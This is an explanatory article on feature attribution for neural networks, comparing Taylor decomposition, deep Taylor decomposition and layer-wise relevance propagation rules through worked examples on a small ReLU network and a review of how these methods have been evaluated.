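# Taylor decomposition and other attribution methods for neural networks: how they compare and what has been tested

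## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input (a pixel, a word, a laboratory measurement) a score for its part in that prediction. The list of scores is the attribution. For an image, the scores have the same layout as the pixels, so researchers usually draw them as a heatmap, with red for pixels that supported the prediction and blue for pixels that counted against it. A doctor might use a heatmap to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. A developer might use one to find out whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray instead of the disease.

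Taylor decomposition, one of dozens of attribution methods, derives its scores from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extended it to deep networks by expanding one neuron at a time. Other methods pass the output backward through the network by fixed rules, use the output's gradient, compare the input with a neutral one, or remove inputs and record how the output changes. All of these methods return a list of scores in the same format, but they don't necessarily measure the same quantity.

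### The function to explain

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in the attribution literature is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

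A classifier has one output for each class, and an attribution explains one of them. The function being explained, f, therefore takes many inputs and returns a single number. That number is usually the logit, which is the class's raw score before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so a class's probability can rise even when its own score stays the same. If two classes both score 2, each has probability 0.5. If the second score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.88. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

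A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(3·x2 − 2·x1)

f = h1 + h2

At the input x = (2, 1), the first neuron receives 4 − 1 = 3 and outputs h1 = 3. The second receives 3 − 4 = −1 and outputs h2 = 0, so f = 3.

Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations, and for each of them f reduces to a plain linear formula.

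| Active neurons | Where | f |
|---|---|---|
| h1 only | x2 < 2·x1 and 3·x2 < 2·x1 | 2·x1 − x2 |
| h1 and h2 | x2 < 2·x1 and 3·x2 > 2·x1 | 2·x2 |
| h2 only | x2 > 2·x1 and 3·x2 > 2·x1 | 3·x2 − 2·x1 |
| neither | x2 > 2·x1 and 3·x2 < 2·x1 | 0 |

The point (2, 1) lies in the area of the first row. If x2 rises past 4/3 while x1 stays at 2, the second neuron switches on and the formula changes to 2·x2, which no longer contains x1.

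Every ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient of f, which is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input, is constant on each piece. Such a piece is usually called a linear region, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identified six non-equivalent definitions in common use. The paper's example network, with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has from three to seven regions depending on the definition. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) gives the definition that matters for Taylor decomposition. It defines the linear region of an input x as all points that have the same gradient as x and can be reached from x without passing through a point with a different gradient. The example network has four regions by this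 definition. In a deep network, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a region may extend only a tiny distance around the input.

### Why linear models are easy and others are not

For a linear model, f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b, attribution is straightforward. Input i adds wi·xi to the output, and the bias b belongs to no input. Practitioners routinely inspect these products when they debug a prediction. The products work as an explanation because each depends on only one input, so changing x1 does not change how much x2 adds.

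A nonlinear function can have more than one correct attribution, depending on the starting point used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this disagreement without error in the example of f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where f = 1. If the comparison is with (0, 0), an even split of one half each seems fair, because neither input produces anything without the other. If the comparison is with (1, 0), where the output is also zero, x2 gets all the credit because only x2 has changed.

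Two methods can divide a prediction differently among its inputs even when they use the same starting point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider f = min(x1, x2), whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the starting point (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole rise to x1, because it is the smaller input and so limits the output. A method from the economics of cost sharing attributes half to each input, because it averages over the orders in which the two could be changed from 0 to their final values. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the first answer but acknowledge that this preference is "somewhat subjective".

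A ReLU network is locally linear, but its inputs also determine which linear formula applies. At (2, 1) the small network computes 2·x1 − x2, and one could use the product of each coefficient and its input as the attribution. However, the formula does not show that the second neuron is inactive there because x1 is large relative to x2.

### Conservation and positivity

Since no single rule is the obvious choice, researchers have tried to narrow the options by stating properties that a good attribution should have. In the deep Taylor paper, Montavon and colleagues start from two such properties. They assume that f is never negative and that f(x) = 0 means the object is absent from the image. They write R_p(x) for the relevance of pixel p, its share of the output.

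A heatmap is conservative if, for every input, the relevances add up to the output: Σ R_p(x) = f(x). This requirement goes back to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Other methods compare the input with a baseline, which is an input that stands for "no information". Their version of the requirement, called completeness, is that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

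A heatmap is positive if R_p(x) ≥ 0 for every pixel p and every input x. If it also satisfies conservation, every score must be zero when f(x) = 0. Without positivity, large positive and negative scores could cancel out and still satisfy conservation.

Conservation only constrains what the scores add up to, but requiring positivity means assuming that the network treats nothing in the image as evidence against the class, which can be false. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues blanked out pixels with negative scores in an image of a handwritten digit, and the network's output for that digit went up. The small network contains negative evidence by construction, since x2 enters the first neuron with a weight of −1.

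How little the two properties achieve is clear from a pair of heatmaps that Montavon and colleagues give themselves. The first spreads the output evenly over all d pixels:

R_p(x) = f(x)/d for every p

The second puts everything on the first pixel:

R_1(x) = f(x), and R_p(x) = 0 for every other p

Both heatmaps are conservative and positive. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and an output of 10, the first gives 0.001 to every pixel, and the second gives 10 to the pixel in the corner and 0 to the rest. Neither explains anything, because anyone who knows f(x) can draw them without the weights or even the image. Two networks with the same output would receive identical heatmaps, even if one responded to the animal in the photograph and the other to the grass behind it.

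Montavon and colleagues conclude that no list of properties written in advance can capture everything that makes a heatmap meaningful, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest implicitly. Their algorithm is a Taylor expansion around a root point, a point where the function is zero. The reasons for believing a heatmap must then come from the derivation of the algorithm or from tests of its results, not from the fact that its scores add up to the prediction.

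### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Attributing a prediction to its inputs can mean asking how strongly the output reacts to a small change in an input, how much of the output the input accounts for, or what the output would be if the input were absent. Much of the confusion about attribution comes from treating these three questions as one.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from contribution with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The sensitivities are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so an investor with an extra dollar should put it in the second investment. But if the investor had placed $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity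 and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes the same distinction for images, where sensitivity concerns what makes an image more or less a car and contribution concerns what makes it a car.

In this example, removal and contribution give the same answer, since the investor would have $105,000 less without the first investment. In a nonlinear model, these measures can differ from each other and from sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the sensitivity is zero, yet setting the input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. Removal and contribution differ for x1·x2 at (1, 1), where removing either input reduces the output by 1. The two removal effects add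 up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a total of 1.

A network needs a value in every input position, so "removing" a pixel means painting it black or grey, or blurring it, and the measured effect depends on which replacement is used. The altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then fall because the image is unusual rather than because the pixel is important.

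Mixing up the questions leads to wrong conclusions. Consider t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2 and keeps falling. With one input and a baseline of zero, any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score equal to t(x). At x = 1.5 the score is +0.5, but raising x lowers the output. At x = 2 the score is 0, but the output still falls by one unit for each unit increase in x.

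In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on methods that satisfy completeness and treat a sum of one-input functions term by term. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no procedure that uses only these methods' scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether it responds to the input at all. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models. Still, people do draw such conclusions from scores in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

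### Why there is no correct attribution to check against

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for a real network, so a method's scores can't be checked against them. Sixt and Landgraf describe the problem as circular, because people want an explanation when they do not understand the network, but they need to understand it to judge the explanation. If a heatmap for "boat" highlights the water, the method may have failed, or the network may in fact recognise boats by the water around them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these two possibilities, so they turned to axioms instead.

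Human judgement is a poor test of an attribution method. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour heatmaps that match their expectations, which penalises a method for being accurate about a network that works in an unexpected way. Scoring heatmaps against hand-drawn outlines of the object has the same weakness. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method also highlights the leaf. The leaf may well have contributed to the prediction, but a score based on the butterfly's outline would count those pixels as errors.

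Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". The first is the set of features that determine the label in the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's output, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. An attribution method should be judged against the second. In natural data, though, finding that set requires removing features, which introduces artefacts.

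They build artificial data from parts that can be removed cleanly, and define a part's true importance as the change in the model's output when that part is removed. This avoids the artefacts, but it also means that attributions are judged only against the effect of removal. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), with zero standing for absence, the true scores under this definition are 1 and 1. A method that divides the output evenly, giving each input one half, would count as wrong. Faithfulness, the usual word for how accurately an attribution reflects what the network does, therefore has several measures that are not equivalent.

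## How does Taylor decomposition produce a heatmap?

### Origin in econometrics

Taylor decomposition has its roots in labour economics. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca published a way to split the average wage gap between two groups, such as men and women, into a part explained by their characteristics and an unexplained part. An economist fits a linear wage model to each group, then multiplies one group's coefficient for each characteristic by the difference between the two groups' averages. The sum of these products is the explained part. If men average 12 years of experience and women 10, and each year adds 0.03 to the logarithm of a man's wage, experience explains 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 of the gap in log wages. The unexplained part comes from differences between the coefficients, and economists often read it as a sign of discrimination.

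*The Taylor Decomposition* (Bazen and Joutard, 2013) showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion and used this to extend it to nonlinear models. Partial derivatives replace the coefficients, and there is a remainder that linear models do not have. *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models* (Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou, 2016) removed the remainder by averaging each partial derivative along the straight line between the two groups' averages. Integrated gradients averages the gradient in the same way between a baseline and the input. Economists also knew that the size of the explained part depends on which group serves as the reference. Attributions in a neural network likewise depend on the choice of comparison point.

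Bach and colleagues used Taylor expansions to explain image classifiers in 2015. In these classifiers, a positive output means that the object is present, a negative output means that it is absent, and zero means that the classifier is most uncertain. They explained each prediction relative to a point where the output is zero. Montavon and colleagues released their neuron-by-neuron version as a preprint in December 2015 and published it in a journal in 2017.

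### Expanding the whole network

The first-order Taylor expansion of f around a point x̃ is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ g_p·(x_p − x̃_p) + ε

Here g_p is the partial derivative of f with respect to pixel p, evaluated at x̃, and ε is the remainder. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and drops out. Each remaining term of the sum belongs to one pixel, and that term is the pixel's relevance:

R_p(x) = g_p·(x_p − x̃_p)

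A pixel therefore scores high if its value differs from its value at the root point and the output is sensitive to it there. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A suitable root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the sky and trees unchanged. The difference x − x̃ is then nonzero only at the building's pixels, so only those pixels can receive relevance.

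The remainder ε contains the second- and higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues leave these terms out because most of them involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among individual pixels. The scores then add up to f(x) − ε, so conservation holds only if ε is zero.

The size of the remainder depends on the root point. In the earlier example, f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), both partial derivatives are zero at the root (0, 0), so both inputs score 0 and the entire output is in the remainder. At the root (1, 0), the partial derivatives are 0 and 1, so x1 scores 0, x2 scores 1 and the remainder is zero. The root (0, 1) swaps the two scores. The last two roots are equally close to (1, 1), and Bach and colleagues suggest averaging over the roots in such cases, which gives each input a score of one half.

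Both groups prefer a root point close to x. A nearby root keeps the remainder small, and it removes the object while changing little else. The nearest root x̃ minimises ‖ξ − x‖² over all valid inputs ξ with f(ξ) = 0. For a continuously differentiable function on an unrestricted input space, the gradient at x̃ points in the same direction as x − x̃. Each score is then a product of two numbers with the same sign, so no score is negative.

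If f is never negative, as the deep Taylor paper assumes, every root is a minimum. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, so all the scores would be zero. A ReLU function instead has a crease at the edge of its positive region, with a slope of zero on one side. The calculation uses the slope on the side where the function is positive.

In the small network from the previous section, the roots of f fill a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the origin is the root nearest to the input (2, 1). Along the straight line between the two points, f equals 2·x1 − x2, so the partial derivatives are 2 and −1. The scores are

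R_1 = 2·(2 − 0) = 4

R_2 = −1·(1 − 0) = −1

The scores add up to 3, the network's output. The score of x2 is negative even though the origin is the nearest root. Using the nearest root guarantees positive scores only for differentiable functions, and this function is not differentiable at the origin, where several creases meet.

The same calculation works for any ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t also multiplies its output by t. We can therefore shrink x almost to the origin without leaving its linear region, and use the end point as the root. In their tutorial on interpretation methods, Montavon and colleagues show that the remainder is then zero and that the relevance of each input is the partial derivative at x times the input's value, an attribution known as gradient × input.

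Sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by its squared partial derivative, also fits the formula if the expansion point is x̃ = x − δ∇f(x), where δ is tiny. Pixel p then scores δ times its squared partial derivative. However, this point is not a root, and almost all of the output remains in the term f(x̃), which is not distributed to the pixels.

### Why the search for a root fails on deep networks

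Finding the nearest root of a deep network usually takes an iterative search that evaluates and differentiates the whole network at every step. Montavon and colleagues found that this required too much computation for the large image classifiers in their experiments. The problem is also non-convex in general, so a search can get stuck without reaching the nearest root.

Bach and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less computation, for classifiers whose output can be positive or negative. It starts from a second image x′ whose output has the opposite sign to that of x. The output must be zero somewhere on the line between x and x′, and repeatedly narrowing the interval locates this root. The root is a blend of the two images and can be far from the root nearest to x.

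A successful search can still return a useless root, because in large networks the nearest root often looks identical to the original image. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, attribute this partly to the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if a minute change to each one lowers the output by 0.0002, the total drop is about 10. Such a root is an adversarial example, an input altered imperceptibly so that the network's output changes sharply. The difference x − x̃ then looks like faint noise spread over the image, whereas in the building example it showed the building.

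The gradient is also noisy. Samek and colleagues fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracked its output for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did. This effect, known as shattered gradients, grows with network depth, and it adds noise to any heatmap computed by multiplying by the gradient. They add that some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to many. A prediction combines both kinds of effect, and there may be no single root at which a linear expansion captures them all.

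### One expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues avoid the search by expanding each neuron separately. A single ReLU neuron changes slope at only one boundary, so simple algebra is enough to find its roots. Deep Taylor decomposition starts at the output and works back to the pixels. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and each of those adds up the shares it receives. If every step conserves relevance, the pixel scores add up to the output. If no step produces a negative share, no pixel score is negative.

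In the small network, the output neuron computes f = h1 + h2, and its relevance is f. The outputs of ReLU neurons cannot be negative, so the only possible root is h1 = h2 = 0. The slope with respect to each hidden neuron is 1, so each neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is 3 for the first and 0 for the second.

The next step passes this relevance on to the inputs. Consider a hidden neuron whose relevance equals its activation:

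R = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b), with b ≤ 0

The bias condition guarantees that a root exists, because the neuron's output at the origin is ReLU(b) = 0. If R is zero, the input is already a root and there is nothing to pass on. If R is positive, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Choose a search direction v = (v1, …, vd) and look for a root among the points x − t·v, where t is a positive number.
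2. At such a point, the sum inside the ReLU is R − t·Σ w_k·v_k. It reaches zero when t = R / Σ w_k·v_k.
3. The root is x̃ = x − t·v for this value of t, so input i differs from its value at the root by t·v_i.
4. The neuron's slope with respect to input i is w_i. Slope times difference gives the share of input i:

R_i = R · w_i·v_i / Σ w_k·v_k

The fractions add up to 1, so the neuron's relevance is conserved whatever the search direction. The decomposition has no remainder because the neuron is linear between the input and the root. The bias affects R, the amount of relevance to divide, but the proportions depend only on the weights and the search direction. The root should be a possible input, so the choice of direction depends on which values the inputs can take.

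**Any real numbers: the w² rule.** With no restriction on the inputs, the nearest root lies in the direction of steepest descent, which is v_i = w_i. Substituting this into the formula gives

R_i = R · w_i² / Σ w_k²

The first neuron of the small network has weights 2 and −1 and relevance 3. The squared weights are 4 and 1, so x1 receives 4/5 of the relevance, or 2.4, and x2 receives 1/5, or 0.6. The root is (0.8, 1.6), where 2·0.8 − 1.6 = 0. A neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every input, so heatmaps differ between images only because the neurons' relevances differ.

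**Non-negative inputs: the z+ rule.** In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, the inputs to a neuron are the outputs of other ReLU neurons and cannot be negative. The nearest root may break this condition. For a neuron with weights 2 and 1 and no bias at the input (3, 0), the nearest root is (0.6, −1.2), which no layer of ReLU neurons could produce. Montavon and colleagues therefore search in a different direction, reducing the inputs with positive weights toward zero in proportion to their values and leaving the rest unchanged. In the formula, v_i = x_i if w_i is positive and v_i = 0 otherwise. At the far end of this search, only zero or negative terms remain in the neuron's sum, so there must be a root on the way. Writing w_i⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero if it is not, the rule is

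R_i = R · x_i·w_i⁺ / Σ x_k·w_k⁺

For the first neuron of the small network, only x1 has a positive weight. Reducing it from 2 to 0.5 brings the neuron's sum to zero, so the root is (0.5, 1) and the scores are 3 and 0.

**Bounded pixels: the zB rule.** Pixel values lie between a lower bound l_i and an upper bound u_i, and the rule assumes that zero lies within this range. The search moves inputs with positive weights toward their lower bounds and inputs with negative weights toward their upper bounds. This gives v_i = x_i − l_i for positive weights and v_i = x_i − u_i for negative ones. The shares are

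R_i = R · q_i / Σ q_k, where q_i = w_i·v_i

Suppose both inputs of the small network range from 0 to 3. Then v = (2, −2) and q = (4, 2), so the scores are 2 and 1 and the root is (1, 2). Under the z+ rule an input of zero never receives relevance. Under the zB rule a black pixel can receive it if a neuron has a negative weight for that pixel, because the neuron's output is then higher than it would be if the pixel were white.

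The table compares the results for the input (2, 1).

| Expansion | Root point | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| w² rule | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| z+ rule | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| zB rule, inputs from 0 to 3 | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3, but the score of x2 ranges from −1 to 1. The weight of x2 is always −1, and its score changes only because the rules compare the input with different points. Compared with the origin, x2 has risen from 0 to 1, which lowers the output, but compared with the root of the w² rule, it has fallen from 1.6 to 1, which raises the output. The z+ rule compares two points with the same x2, so x2 receives no relevance. The scores can also depend on the input bounds. If the inputs could range from 0 to 5, the zB rule would give 1.5 to each input for the same network and input values.

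The difference between expanding the whole network and expanding each neuron is larger when both hidden neurons are active. At the input (2, 1.5), h1 = 2.5, h2 = 0.5 and f is again 3. The z+ rule assigns the first neuron's relevance to x1 and the second's to x2, so x1 scores 2.5 and x2 scores 0.5. But in this region the whole network computes f = 2·x2, and expanding that around the origin gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 3. Raising x1 raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount, so f does not change. The z+ rule leaves out this cancellation because it drops the negative weight in each neuron.

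Expanding the whole network can make scores jump. At (2, 4/3), where the second neuron switches on, gradient × input jumps from about (4, −1.33) to (0, 2.67), although the output changes continuously. The z+ scores are about (2.67, 0) on both sides. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues found the same contrast in a small network that computes the larger of two inputs. They also moved a handwritten digit across the input of a trained network. Gradient × input scores varied strongly from one position to the next, while deep Taylor decomposition scores changed fairly smoothly.

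### Networks with several hidden layers

With one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, so the function to expand is known. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. A neuron may respond strongly to an edge but have little relevance because no neuron above it uses that edge. Expanding the neuron's relevance requires a relevance model, which is Montavon and colleagues' term for a formula that gives the relevance in terms of the neuron's inputs.

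One of the two proposed models, the min-max model, is a small additional network trained to predict a neuron's relevance from the activations below it and the relevances above it. Relevance is then conserved only to within the prediction error, and large networks would need a lot of extra training.

The training-free relevance model avoids this by using the form of the z+ rule. If the layer above has already passed its relevance down by that rule, the relevance of neuron k is its activation h_k times a factor:

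R_k = h_k · c_k, where c_k = Σ_l ( w_kl⁺·R_l / Σ_m h_m·w_ml⁺ )

Here l runs over the neurons in the layer above, and m over all the neurons in k's own layer. Under the assumption that c_k is positive and stays constant when the neuron's inputs change, R_k behaves like an ordinary ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by c_k. This factor cancels out of the fractions in the propagation rules, so the rules for one hidden layer apply again. The relevances in the next layer down then have the same form, and the procedure can continue to the pixels.

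The factor c_k is not exactly constant, because h_k appears in its denominator and the relevances R_l also depend on the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that the effect is small because the denominator sums over many neurons. If 100 neurons each contribute 1, doubling one of them changes the sum by 1%. This makes it plausible to treat c_k as constant in wide layers, but it does not bound the error. Sixt and Landgraf also dispute that Taylor's theorem supports the result.

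The assumption also requires every layer except the first to use the z+ rule, because this rule produces relevances of the form activation times factor. The w² rule can give relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, but a product of this form would be zero. The first layer can use the w² or zB rule because there is nothing further to expand.

The z+ rule takes four operations per layer: running the layer forward with its negative weights and biases set to zero, dividing the relevances by the result, sending the quotients backward through the same weights, and multiplying by the activations. A heatmap takes a single forward and backward pass through the network, with no search for a root.

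Trained networks often break the condition that biases are zero or negative. A neuron computing ReLU(x + 1) from a non-negative input has no root. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance. That share never reaches the pixels, so the pixel scores add up to less than the output. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists how to treat the bias and which root point to choose as the two core design decisions in deep Taylor decomposition.

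*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends the relevance model to support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. The relevance is a product of several nonlinear terms, and the method treats every term except one linear term as constant. This approximation is especially accurate when one pair of support vectors dominates the prediction.

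### The original experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They placed two digits side by side in each image and trained networks to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if not. The other digit was a distractor between 4 and 9, so a heatmap that highlighted it was suspect. They kept all biases at zero or below during training, as the theory requires. When they expanded the network as a whole, they did so around the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value.

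In a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, all the methods gave most of the relevance to the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also highlighted the empty border of the image. Expanding the whole network gave selective but incomplete heatmaps and lost a large part of the relevance. The w² rule produced blurred heatmaps that did not line up well with the digits. The zB rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

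Montavon and colleagues then trained a network with two such hidden layers and pooling between them. They report that expanding the whole network now assigned spurious relevance to the distractor, while deep Taylor decomposition was less affected. The trained and training-free relevance models gave heatmaps of similar quality, which is some evidence that treating c_k as constant did little harm in this network.

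These experiments measured only conservation and positivity. For each method, the researchers plotted the sum of the pixel scores against the network's output and counted the negative scores. The training-free version passed both checks because both properties follow from its rules when no bias is positive. The researchers made the other comparisons by looking at the heatmaps. The distractor digit made this more informative than usual, since they knew where the relevant digit was.

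The second set of experiments applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two existing networks trained on ImageNet photographs. These experiments used the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in the others, skipped the normalisation layers, and added up the scores of each pixel's three colour channels. The preprint shows eight photographs and the journal article four, along with a separate picture of a volcano. The heatmaps placed relevance on a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and both frogs in a picture of two, whereas sensitivity analysis favoured one of the frogs. The heatmap was diffuse for a group of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour.

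The heatmaps for the two networks looked much alike, though GoogleNet's were sharper. Montavon and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the method works independently of the architecture. But the heatmaps would also look alike if they depended mainly on the image and little on the network, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Some details did come from the architecture. In a close-up of the volcano, the heatmaps showed the spacing at which each network's first layer samples the image, every four pixels in CaffeNet and every two in GoogleNet.

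Montavon and colleagues' paper was mainly theoretical, so they left a broad comparison with other methods to a separate study by the same five researchers. The supplement to the preprint does visually compare deep Taylor heatmaps with those from the earlier rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. They found that deep Taylor heatmaps were similar in quality across networks and datasets without any tuning, while the best settings for the earlier rules varied. With good settings, the earlier rules gave sharper heatmaps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but the researchers could not yet explain why.

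## What does layer-wise relevance propagation add to the Taylor rules?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output backward from layer to layer, as deep Taylor decomposition does, but it does not need a root point. Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, five months before the deep Taylor preprint, and the z+ rule is a special case of one of their rules. LRP has more rules to choose from, some of which give negative scores. Practitioners can also use different rules in different layers, so two LRP heatmaps of the same prediction can look very different.

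### Conservation and proportional shares

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints. As in deep Taylor decomposition, each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total is the same in every layer. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare relevance to electric current, which flows out of each junction in a circuit at the same rate as it flows in.

These constraints do not determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose output is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 4 and −1, the output is 3 and the scores are 2.4 and 0.6. The second input appears to support the prediction, although it lowered the output.

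They therefore kept the signs. The contribution of input i to a neuron is z_i = x_i·w_i, the amount it adds to the neuron's sum. The basic rule, now known as LRP-0, is

R_i = R · z_i / Σ z_k

For the input (2, 1), the first hidden neuron in the small network receives contributions of 4 and −1 and has a relevance of 3, so the scores are 4 and −1, the same as gradient × input. The rule uses no second input for comparison, and because it uses no derivatives, it also applies to functions that are not differentiable.

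### Three refinements

LRP-0 becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9 and a relevance of 1 passes on 100 and −99. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

R_i = R · z_i / (Σ z_k + ε·sign(Σ z_k))

With ε = 0.1, this neuron passes relevances of 50 and −49.5 to its inputs and loses half of its relevance. A neuron whose contributions sum to 10 loses 1%. The rule therefore suppresses relevance passing through neurons with weak or conflicting inputs, but it does not conserve relevance exactly.

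LRP-αβ divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

R_i = R · (α·z_i⁺ / Σ z_k⁺ − β·z_i⁻ / Σ z_k⁻), with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z_i⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_i⁻ is the same for negative contributions. (Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the hidden neuron passes 6 to x1 and −3 to x2. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second term is zero and the neuron passes on twice its relevance, unless the software treats this case separately. The output neuron of the small network has no negative contributions, so the examples here use the rule only for the hidden neurons.

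LRP-γ, a later addition from 2019, strengthens the positive weights without removing the negative ones:

R_i = R · x_i·(w_i + γ·w_i⁺) / Σ x_k·(w_k + γ·w_k⁺)

With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The contributions become 8 and −1, and the scores are 3·8/7 ≈ 3.43 and −3/7 ≈ −0.43. As γ grows, the scores approach those of the z+ rule.

The table gives the scores of x1 and x2 for the inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.5). The network outputs 3 for both. At (2, 1.5), both hidden neurons are active and f = 2·x2.

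| Rule in the hidden layer | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −1 | 0, 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3, −0.75 | 1.52, 0.43 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 3.75, −0.75 | 2.34, 0.66 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.43, −0.43 | 2.68, 0.32 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 10 | 3.07, −0.07 | 2.54, 0.46 |
| z+ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 6, −3 | 4.5, −1.5 |

At (2, 1.5), LRP-0 gives x1 a score of zero because small changes to x1 do not affect the output. Setting γ to just 0.25 moves most of the relevance to x1. With α = 2 and β = 1, x2 scores −1.5, although raising x2 raises the output. These scores don't consistently match the effect of removing an input either. Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 3 to 4, which fits its negative score, but setting x1 to zero raises it to 4.5, and x1 has a large positive score.

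### Taylor derivations after the fact

Several of these rules were in use before researchers found Taylor derivations for them. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues list LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the z+ rule as forms of deep Taylor decomposition. They list no such derivation for LRP-αβ with other settings.

For LRP-0 without biases, the root point is the origin. For LRP-γ it lies closer to the input, because the search reduces inputs with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast as the others. In the small network with γ = 1, the root is about (0.29, 0.57), which is 1.77 from the input (2, 1). The origin is 2.24 from the input, and the root of the z+ rule is 1.5 from it. LRP-ε uses a scaled-down copy of the input as its reference point. With ε = 1 this is (0.5, 0.25). The neuron still outputs 0.75 there, which equals the relevance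 that the rule loses. Samek and colleagues argue that a distant reference point brings irrelevant differences into the comparison, and that this explains why LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy.

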